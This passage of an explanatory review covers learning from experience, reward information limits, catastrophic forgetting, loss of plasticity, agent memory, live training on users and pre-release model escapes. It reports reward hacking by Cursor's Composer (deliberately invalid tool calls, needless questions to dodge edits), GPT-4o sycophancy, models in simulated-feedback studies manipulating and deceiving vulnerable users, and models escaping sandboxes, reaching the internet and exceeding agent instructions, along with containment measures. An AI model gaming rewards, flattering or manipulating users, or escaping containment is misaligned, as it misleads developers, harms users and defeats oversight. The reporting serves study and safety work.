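Two other ventures are pursuing related ideas. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab with Javed. Nichols (2026) writes in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab hopes to one day build an agent with a trillion weights that keeps learning on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. In December, Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion to build AI that runs experiments,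 according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. Its founders, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, had led AI work at Google.

### How much can a model learn from a reward?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord objected that reinforcement learning yields very little information for the computation it uses. When a language model learns from human text, every word tells it something. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, it may write thousands of words and then learn only whether the answer was right. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

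H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

Suppose each attempt is 10,000 words long.

| Chance of success | Average information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| One in a million | 0.00002 bits |

If each word of human text carries 2 bits that the model couldn't predict, reading 10,000 words provides 20,000 bits. That is 20,000 times as much as an attempt with an even chance of success provides, and about 250,000 times as much as one with a 1% chance. The model also needs computation to write an attempt before it can train on it.

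These figures overstate the gap in usefulness, because some bits are more useful than others. Many of the 20,000 bits concern names, spelling and word choice, while the single bit from a proof checker shows whether the argument works. Human text also can't supply that bit for a proof nobody has written.

An agent can learn more per attempt by choosing suitable tasks. A task with an even chance of success gives about 12 times as much information as one with a 1% chance, which is one reason for systems such as R-Zero to aim for questions of medium difficulty. An agent can also learn from more than the final score. Silver and Sutton want agents to build a world model that predicts the results of their actions. Such an agent can compare its predictions with what happens at every step, so it gets much more feedback than one that learns from the reward alone. Ord's objection applies most strongly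 to training that uses only a final score.

It is also a stronger argument against starting without human data than against using experience at all. An agent that succeeds once in a million attempts learns almost nothing from a typical attempt. If reading human text first raises its chance of success to 10%, each attempt becomes about 20,000 times as informative. On these numbers, it makes sense to start with human data and then move to experience, as AlphaProof did.

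### Theorems and algorithms in 2026

Models that followed this order proved major theorems in 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that November. VP ≠ VNP is a statement about the limits of algebraic computation and had been an open problem since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions that a computer can check.

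Systems that begin with human data can therefore go beyond what people know, and the current approach is still producing progress. But these results also support part of Silver and Sutton's case, because the models learned by reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and in mathematics a program can check whether an attempt has worked. The results are also hard to explain if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, unless the base model could have found such a proof with enough attempts.

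They provide less evidence about open-endedness, because people had chosen VP ≠ VNP as an important question decades before the models answered it. An open-ended mathematician would also have to come up with questions that turned out to be worth asking.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

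This counts against the view that progress comes mainly from larger training runs. It doesn't show that curiosity or open-ended learning was responsible, because "algorithms" includes every improvement in method, such as better ways of learning from human text. Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company that expects to win through better algorithms may still need a lot of it.

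## Can a neural network keep learning after its first training?

The delivery robot with room for only 100 streets had to keep learning for as long as it worked. Standard neural networks do this badly for two reasons. New training tends to overwrite old abilities (*catastrophic forgetting*), and after long training a network can also get worse at learning anything new (*loss of plasticity*). Both problems have remedies, but researchers have mostly tested them on small networks. Today's AI products therefore learn mainly from the text they are given and from stored notes, and researchers disagree about whether that will be enough.

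### When an agent has to keep learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats every agent as searching through a set of possible policies, either forever or until it eventually stops. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop searching.

Whether a task requires continual learning depends on which agents are compared. In an unchanging city, the best robot among those that can remember only 100 streets never stops learning. If the comparison includes a robot that can memorise the whole city and then stop, the city no longer requires continual learning. *Position* (2026), which argues that agents should keep learning after release, adds that the learning rule also matters. If the rule shrinks the weight changes towards zero, the agent settles on one policy even when its surroundings keep changing.

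### How new training overwrites old abilities

A neural network learns by *gradient descent*. Each training step changes the weights slightly to reduce the error on the current examples, but nothing in the step protects what the network learned from earlier examples.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. In task A its output is w₁ + w₂, and the right answer is 2. In task B its output is w₁ alone, and the right answer is 0. Training on A has left both weights at 1. The network now trains only on B, with a step size that halves w₁ at each step.

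| Steps on task B | w₁ | w₂ | Squared error on B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Many | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The weights 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, so the network has enough capacity. It doesn't find these weights because the training steps for B carry no information about A.

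*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the remedies into three families. The simplest is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the tiny network takes a step on A after every step on B, its weights after ten rounds are about 0.06 and 1.94, which nearly solve both tasks. The drawback is having to keep the old data.

A second remedy is a penalty on changing the weights that mattered before. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (2017), minimises

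error on B + λ Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight is to A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example both weights matter equally to A. With F and λ at 1, training ends at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, which leaves an error of 0.25 on each task. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses the fact that raising w₂ would make up for lowering w₁. It should do better in a large network, where many weights hardly matter to A.

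The third remedy is to freeze the old weights and add new ones. If the tiny network gets a weight w₃ that it uses only in task B, setting w₃ to −1 solves B and leaves A untouched. But the network grows with every task, and it needs a label identifying the current task. In most real use, nothing marks where one task ends and the next begins. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a method that avoids the growth by pruning the network after each task and using the freed space to train it on the next task, though that space eventually runs out.

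Forgetting is substantial in language models too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models on one task after another, and their scores on earlier tasks fell by 11 to 17 percentage points. Replaying 1% of the old data reduced the loss to 3 to 5 points, and using on-policy data for the replay cut the remaining loss by 42% to 46%. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that training a model on a series of new tasks also erodes its safety training and its ability to follow instructions.

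### How a network loses the ability to learn

A network that forgot every old task might still learn each new one perfectly. To measure loss of plasticity separately from forgetting, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, gave networks thousands of equally hard tasks and tested them only on the current one. In each task, a network learned to tell apart photographs of two kinds of thing from the ImageNet collection. It might learn to tell cats from houses, for example, and then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others.

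The networks got up to 88% of the test pictures right on early tasks. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that one network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Accuracy fell similarly with many network designs and step sizes.

In a second test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, adding five at a time. At first, its earlier training gave it an advantage over a network trained from scratch on the same objects. By the end, its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch. Forgetting wasn't the cause, because the network was still being trained on the earlier kinds as new ones were added.

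The team also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, the ant walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When they kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Even with constant friction, the data the ant was learning from changed as its behaviour changed.

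One suspected cause is *dead units*. A typical unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Suppose a unit computes 0.5x − 1, and its input x is always between 0 and 1. The total is at most −0.5, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights don't change the output, so gradient descent never adjusts them. In a test with 800 tasks based on handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died.

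The weights also grew steadily, which tends to slow learning, and the units became more alike, so many of them added nothing. Dohare and colleagues call each of these a partial explanation. Dropout, a common training technique, increased the loss of plasticity without worsening any of the three measures, so there are probably other causes.

Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a little random renewal to ordinary training:

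1. Score each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps.
2. Occasionally pick the lowest-scoring unit and give it new random incoming weights.
3. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that at first it doesn't affect what the network does.
4. Protect it from replacement for a while, because its score also starts at zero.

In the test with 100 kinds of object, replacing about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The ant kept improving throughout its 50 million training steps when replacement was combined with a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also helped a good deal.

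Nobody has run a comparable study on a large language model, which can cost millions of dollars to train even once. In the digit tests, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, and Dohare and colleagues say the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks. A language model that its developers update a few times may never have this problem, though one that learned from its users every day for years might.

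### Context, stored notes and weights

A system can also learn without any change to its network. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system stores what it has learned.

| Where the learning is kept | What it can retain | What it can't retain | Use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Anything in the current session, up to a length limit | Anything after the session ends | Chatbots and agents |
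| External store | Facts, instructions and programs that someone or something has written down | Anything nobody recorded; a note also helps only if the system finds it | Memory features, saved skills, document search |
| Weights | Skills and associations that are hard to put into words | Old abilities, if new training overwrites them | Mostly research |

General models from the leading laboratories apparently still don't update their own weights while people are using them. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" after release. Cursor's coding assistant is a narrow exception, because the company retrains it on users' reactions.

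Anthropic has concentrated on the external store. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced a memory feature in public beta and a process called "dreaming" as a research preview. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) explains that dreaming addresses a difficulty Claude faces in deciding what is worth remembering before it knows what will happen next. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, Claude rereads its logs when idle, corrects its notes and organises them into something like a wiki. While playing Pokémon Red, Claude once wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept falling into the same trap. Claude corrected the note while dreaming and then got past that part of the game.

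In the same game, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and earned one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and earned four badges, and Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. More notes are not always better, but the newer models are better at most things, so their notes may explain only part of the difference.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

If developers do change the weights, how much a model forgets depends on how they train it. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to imitate answers that somebody supplies, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to teach a language model to do maths, answer science questions and use software tools, and to teach a robot model to pick up a can. Both methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but supervised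 fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on unrelated older tests, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

The explanation is about how much the model has to change. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the people who wrote the training data happened to use the one the model rarely gives.

| Answer | Original model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
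|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| Second correct answer | 10% | 14% | 98% |
| Wrong answer | 30% | 1% | 1% |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model (the measure used earlier for information gain) is about 1.1 bits after reinforcement learning and 4.7 bits after fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on the old ones. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models.

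The researchers then checked whether reinforcement learning itself was responsible for the reduced forgetting. For the small network, they worked out which correct labels would change the model least and used those for supervised training. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So forgetting depends more on the choice of training answers than on the algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached much the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They attribute the advantage to on-policy data. Supervised training on answers the model had produced before training began still caused forgetting. Producing fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting considerably, and takes less computation than full reinforcement learning. The benefit may extend to robots, since *Simple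 Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot models on one task after another by reinforcement learning and found little forgetting and no marked loss of plasticity.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning makes some problems unsolvable for a model, even with hundreds of attempts. Both can be true, because a model's average score on older tests can stay the same while it loses some of its rarer ways of solving a problem. On-policy training can also strengthen only the answers a model sometimes gives, so the model is unlikely to learn the name of a newly elected mayor by guessing.

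### Nested learning and sleep

Google's *nested learning*, published in November 2025, changes the network itself. As a standard language model runs, its context changes with every word while its weights stay fixed. Nested learning adds blocks of weights that update at rates between these two, some often and others rarely. Google's test model, Hope, did better than standard models on several benchmarks.

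The slower blocks can still miss things. If one block updates every 1,000 steps and the next every 10,000, the fast block changes ten times before the slow one changes once, and may overwrite something useful in the meantime. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, therefore add a phase in which the model takes no new input. It first consolidates its memory:

1. Calculate the fast block's next weights, but don't use them yet.
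2. Add a small set of new weights to the slow block.
3. Train only these new weights, until the model with the updated fast block behaves like the current model.
4. Switch to the updated fast block.

The model then "dreams" by writing practice texts about recent material and training a separate copy of itself on each text. It gets a reward if the copy does better on a test. This kind of dreaming changes weights, while "dreaming" at Anthropic means editing notes.

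In one experiment, models studied short passages and then answered questions without being able to look at them.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes practice texts | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

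Most of the gain came from the practice texts, which SEAL already used. Even the best method got fewer than half the answers right. The reward for dreaming also depends on a suitable test, which an assistant in daily use often wouldn't have.

The benefit of consolidation was clearer when models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied only on its context lost most of what it had gained. Hope with three consolidation stages did almost as well as when it learned each language separately.

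Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, says in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* that the method in the original nested learning paper is "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He also points out that people still have to prepare the training data. The paper's Hope models had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

### Benchmarks for learning on the job

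An agent can get a better score on its tenth task because it learned from the first nine, or because the tenth was easier. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that storing a note, or even doing better on one task, isn't enough to show continual learning. The improvement should also last despite delay and interference, adapt when the world changes, and carry over to new situations.

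Several benchmarks from 2026 test parts of this ability. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, which gives agents controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks to see whether they remember earlier work and combine what they learned. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is modelled on office work and has 120 series of five related assignments, covering 89 professions. Human experts wrote its 16,125 marking criteria.

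*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can discover a hidden pattern in one task and use it in later ones. Its tasks cover six areas, including software, database queries and epidemic forecasting. 杨 reports that on the benchmark's database questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses about its mistakes, while the later Claude Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked.

### Are long contexts and notes enough?

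In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that it was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought it might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert argued that learning in larger systems built with existing methods would end up looking just like human learning. The publication Transformer, which reports all these views, also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expected language models to transform society even if they never learned continually.

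There is a strong practical case for having a model keep notes instead of changing its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that each change to the weights requires training equipment and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks catastrophic forgetting. It proposes a frozen model with an external memory that records signals companies already have, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to edit a draft.

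But a system has to find a note before using it. 杨 describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude about 350,000 internal documents, roughly 420 million tokens (words and pieces of words). The longest contexts Transformer mentions hold about 2 million tokens, less than half a percent of that. Loading many notes in advance doesn't solve the problem, because they take up space in the context and make the model worse at following instructions.

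Some skills are also hard to write down. Notes seem good enough to teach a new employee or a language model a simple fact, such as that a client dislikes phone calls. But learning to judge from the tone of an email whether that client is about to cancel might take hundreds of examples, and a page of advice may not capture what the employee has learned. For skills like this, a model may need either a very long context full of examples or new weights.

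Lambert's view allows the weights to change over time, since developers replace their models every few months and can train each new one on what earlier ones encountered. In the meantime, an assistant could keep notes on a client. The disagreement is then partly about whether a few months is too long to wait, which matters more for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen than for a program that drafts contracts.

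## What happens when a model trains on real users or reaches the live internet?

Some companies now train a model on its live users, which has cut the wait for an updated version from months to hours. Users give the model more realistic feedback than a simulation does, but the model can raise its reward by avoiding hard tasks, flattering people or changing what they want. Models can also gain access to the internet before they are released. In 2026, OpenAI paused its most advanced training after one of its models did so.

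### How Cursor trains on its users

Cursor makes software for programmers. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions people accept.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how to turn this data into a reward. Suppose the company wants a suggestion to appear only if it has at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The model can earn 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

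0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. If the chance is only 10%, the average reward is −0.15, and the model should show nothing. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The method needs on-policy data, because its formula for adjusting the weights works only on suggestions from the version being trained. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before it can update again. Each round took between 1.5 and 2 hours.

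The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The improvement was that users had fewer bad suggestions to reject. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a whole task. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a loop with five steps:

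1. Release a checkpoint to users.
2. Collect billions of tokens from their sessions, and turn their reactions into rewards.
3. Calculate how to adjust all the weights, and update them.
4. Test the new version to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If the results are good, release it and start again.

The whole loop takes about five hours. Cursor ran an *A/B test* of the results on Composer 1.5, giving two groups of users different versions at the same time.

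| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay in responding | −10.3% |

The first two gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor a margin of error.

Models still learn mostly from simulated training, and live training adds to it. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite accurately, but they find it much harder to simulate the programmer, who may give vague instructions or change their mind. To try to capture some of this behavior, Cursor built its own test suite, CursorBench, from tasks in its engineers' sessions. The typical request is only 390 characters long, but the typical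 solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking during live training. In the first, Composer learned to write invalid *tool calls* on purpose. A tool call is a command the agent writes to read a file or run a program, and it has to follow a fixed format. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so a task that ended in one never counted against the model.

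Suppose Composer gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. If it has a 20% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt gets 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken tool call gets 0. With these numbers, cheating with a broken call gets a higher average reward whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which get −1, so even an attempt that will probably fail is the better choice.

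In the second case, Composer learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it could put off a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor couldn't penalise all questions, because a good question helps when the request is ambiguous. If the habit had continued, the proportion of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

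Tab also scores zero for making no suggestion, but this is intentional, because the programmer just keeps typing. The same score can be a loophole for an agent that is asked to fix a bug and produces a broken command, because it has wasted the programmer's time.

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and can notice when the model hasn't helped, so each attempted hack in effect reveals a problem that developers can fix.

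This is probably true of failures that users notice and the company records. Someone whose agent keeps issuing broken commands will complain or stop using it. But in the first case, Cursor was throwing away the examples that showed the problem. In the second, the reward encouraged the needless questions, and Cursor found them through monitoring.

The argument also depends on the reward matching what users want, and reward hacking happens when it doesn't. For example, an edit might fix a bug but introduce a security flaw that nobody finds for a year. The edit would stay in the code and count as a success. Simulated training has similar problems. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a model that began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and Cursor sometimes had to add rewards to correct such habits. Real users can expose some faults that a simulation misses, but not those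 they like or never see.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Users liked a fault in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

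In a hypothetical example, someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.9 with users.

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

At 20%, the ratings don't change which answer training favours, but at 50% training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin.

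OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's test results for the update were generally good, although none of its release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the model had trained on. If training teaches a model to please people rather than help them, the change will look like an improvement in a test that measures whether people are pleased.

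OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so a slow schedule doesn't prevent the problem. It is unclear how much of the fault came from ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed, even though each had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before future releases and would block a release over bad behaviour even if an A/B test looked good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage answers that people like at first but later regret. But rewarding satisfaction over months also gives the model a stronger incentive to change what satisfies people.

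### Changing the users

A system that learns from people can improve its score by serving them better or by changing who they are and what they want. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change that a system causes in its own input data.

Suppose a news app has 50 readers who click only on football and 50 with varied interests. It predicts the football fans' clicks correctly 90% of the time and the others' 60% of the time, for an average of 75%. If it shows everyone football, the other readers may leave, which raises its average accuracy to 90% even though it predicts no reader's clicks better than before. Or they may stay and become more interested in football, which also makes them easier to predict. Such shifts aren't always bad, since a collision alarm also changes its own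 data when it prevents crashes.

Krueger and colleagues point out that a system that could benefit from changing its users may still not learn to do it, because what it learns depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. In their simple test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

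The program can get a better score by making a worse prediction. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

Programs did not learn this trick under ordinary training, which uses only the current error. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A copy that had made its future task easier had a lower error when the copies were compared, so it was more likely to survive. With large populations, the programs often learned the trick, although nobody had changed the reward.

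Setting an algorithm to optimise only immediate reward is not a reliable defence. In a second test, a program could give up some immediate reward to earn more in the next round. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, was set this way and trained without a population, but it still gave up immediate reward most of the time in three out of five runs.

The researchers also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increased people's interest in it, and people used the service less if it showed them articles they didn't like. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker ones may have been unable to exploit shifts in their audience.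 Because the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, the result shows that a training method can amplify them, but it doesn't measure how large they are in real news services.

One remedy is to keep moving each learner to a different group of users, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it has made. This largely worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

A company that repeatedly releases a model and keeps the versions that users respond to best is also selecting on results, though much less aggressively than population-based training. For example, programmers might gradually stop reading Cursor Tab's suggestions before accepting them. The acceptance rate and the model's reward would then rise even if the suggestions were no better. An A/B test might miss this, since both groups could have picked up the habit before the test began. Cursor has not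 reported this effect, and its published results can't rule it out.

### Experiments with simulated feedback

Krueger and colleagues used very small programs. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in situations modelled on practical use. The models reliably learned extreme ways to get good feedback, including manipulation and deception.

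When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find. If an evaluator reads 100 conversations chosen at random, two on average will be with vulnerable users, and there is a 13% chance that none will be. An evaluator who talks to the model directly may not see the problem, because the model behaves appropriately with people who aren't vulnerable. Average ratings won't reveal it either, since manipulated users give good ratings.

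OpenAI could see within days that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, because the change was noticeable across ordinary conversations. A model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use much longer. But Williams and Carroll's experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how often real feedback would teach a model to flatter only a few users.

### Models that reach the internet before release

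Cursor and OpenAI chose to train on their users, but in other cases models have reached outside systems during development without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that models had escaped a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for testing, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, after the company accidentally connected them to the internet.

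OpenAI's models had been running without the usual safeguards because the company expected the sandbox to contain them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). Testing a model without safeguards can be useful because it shows what the model can do. But if the sandbox fails, there may be nothing else to stop the model.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

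OpenAI announced a second pause in training in late September, and said on 23 October that it had resumed. It had paused because a research model gained limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model also connected to another company's chatbot, according to 凤凰网. Just before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that in one case, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents didn't appear to have exposed any nonpublic information. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

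### Training without the internet

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and plans to continue until it judges its safeguards sufficient. It had already cut some connections after the Hugging Face incident. It then had AI agents search the remaining connections for weaknesses, and they found weaknesses in almost all of them. The company has since fixed software, tightened its network restrictions and told its suppliers what it found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this search as continuous testing of the containment by the company's strongest models.

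日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. A separate system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a job running 1,000 copies of a model, each acting every five seconds, could take 7,000 more actions. Someone or something also has to notice the problem before the order is given, so the automatic stop and the network restrictions probably matter more than the 35-second system.

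During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposed that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour can appear each time models become more capable. Unlike testing only finished models, the proposal addresses the harm a model can cause before it is finished.

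Cursor's experience helps explain a drawback of training offline. An agent trained offline to browse the web has to practise on copies of websites, which can't reproduce everything that happens when other people use and change the real ones. Some of its mistakes may therefore appear only once it has a live connection.

OpenAI tries to limit the harm by reviewing a model before its own staff use it and again before release. Staff use had proved valuable earlier in the year, when OpenAI gave a few employees access to a model that could work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

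## What new risks come from exploring and learning without an end?

Exploration can do lasting harm outside games, because an agent can't always start over after a fatal mistake as it can in Atari. Learning without an end adds other risks. People can't fully predict what an open-ended system will produce, its goals may drift, and it may learn to manipulate the feedback meant to correct it. In experiments, agents have already refused fewer harmful requests after learning from their own work, but the worries about goals are based mostly on argument. Continued learning can also fix mistakes, and open-ended search can help people find them.

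### Why a guarantee of success means trying everything

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Researchers call such an environment *ergodic*. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption. They studied agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that in any environment a computer could simulate,

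V* − V → 0, with probability 1

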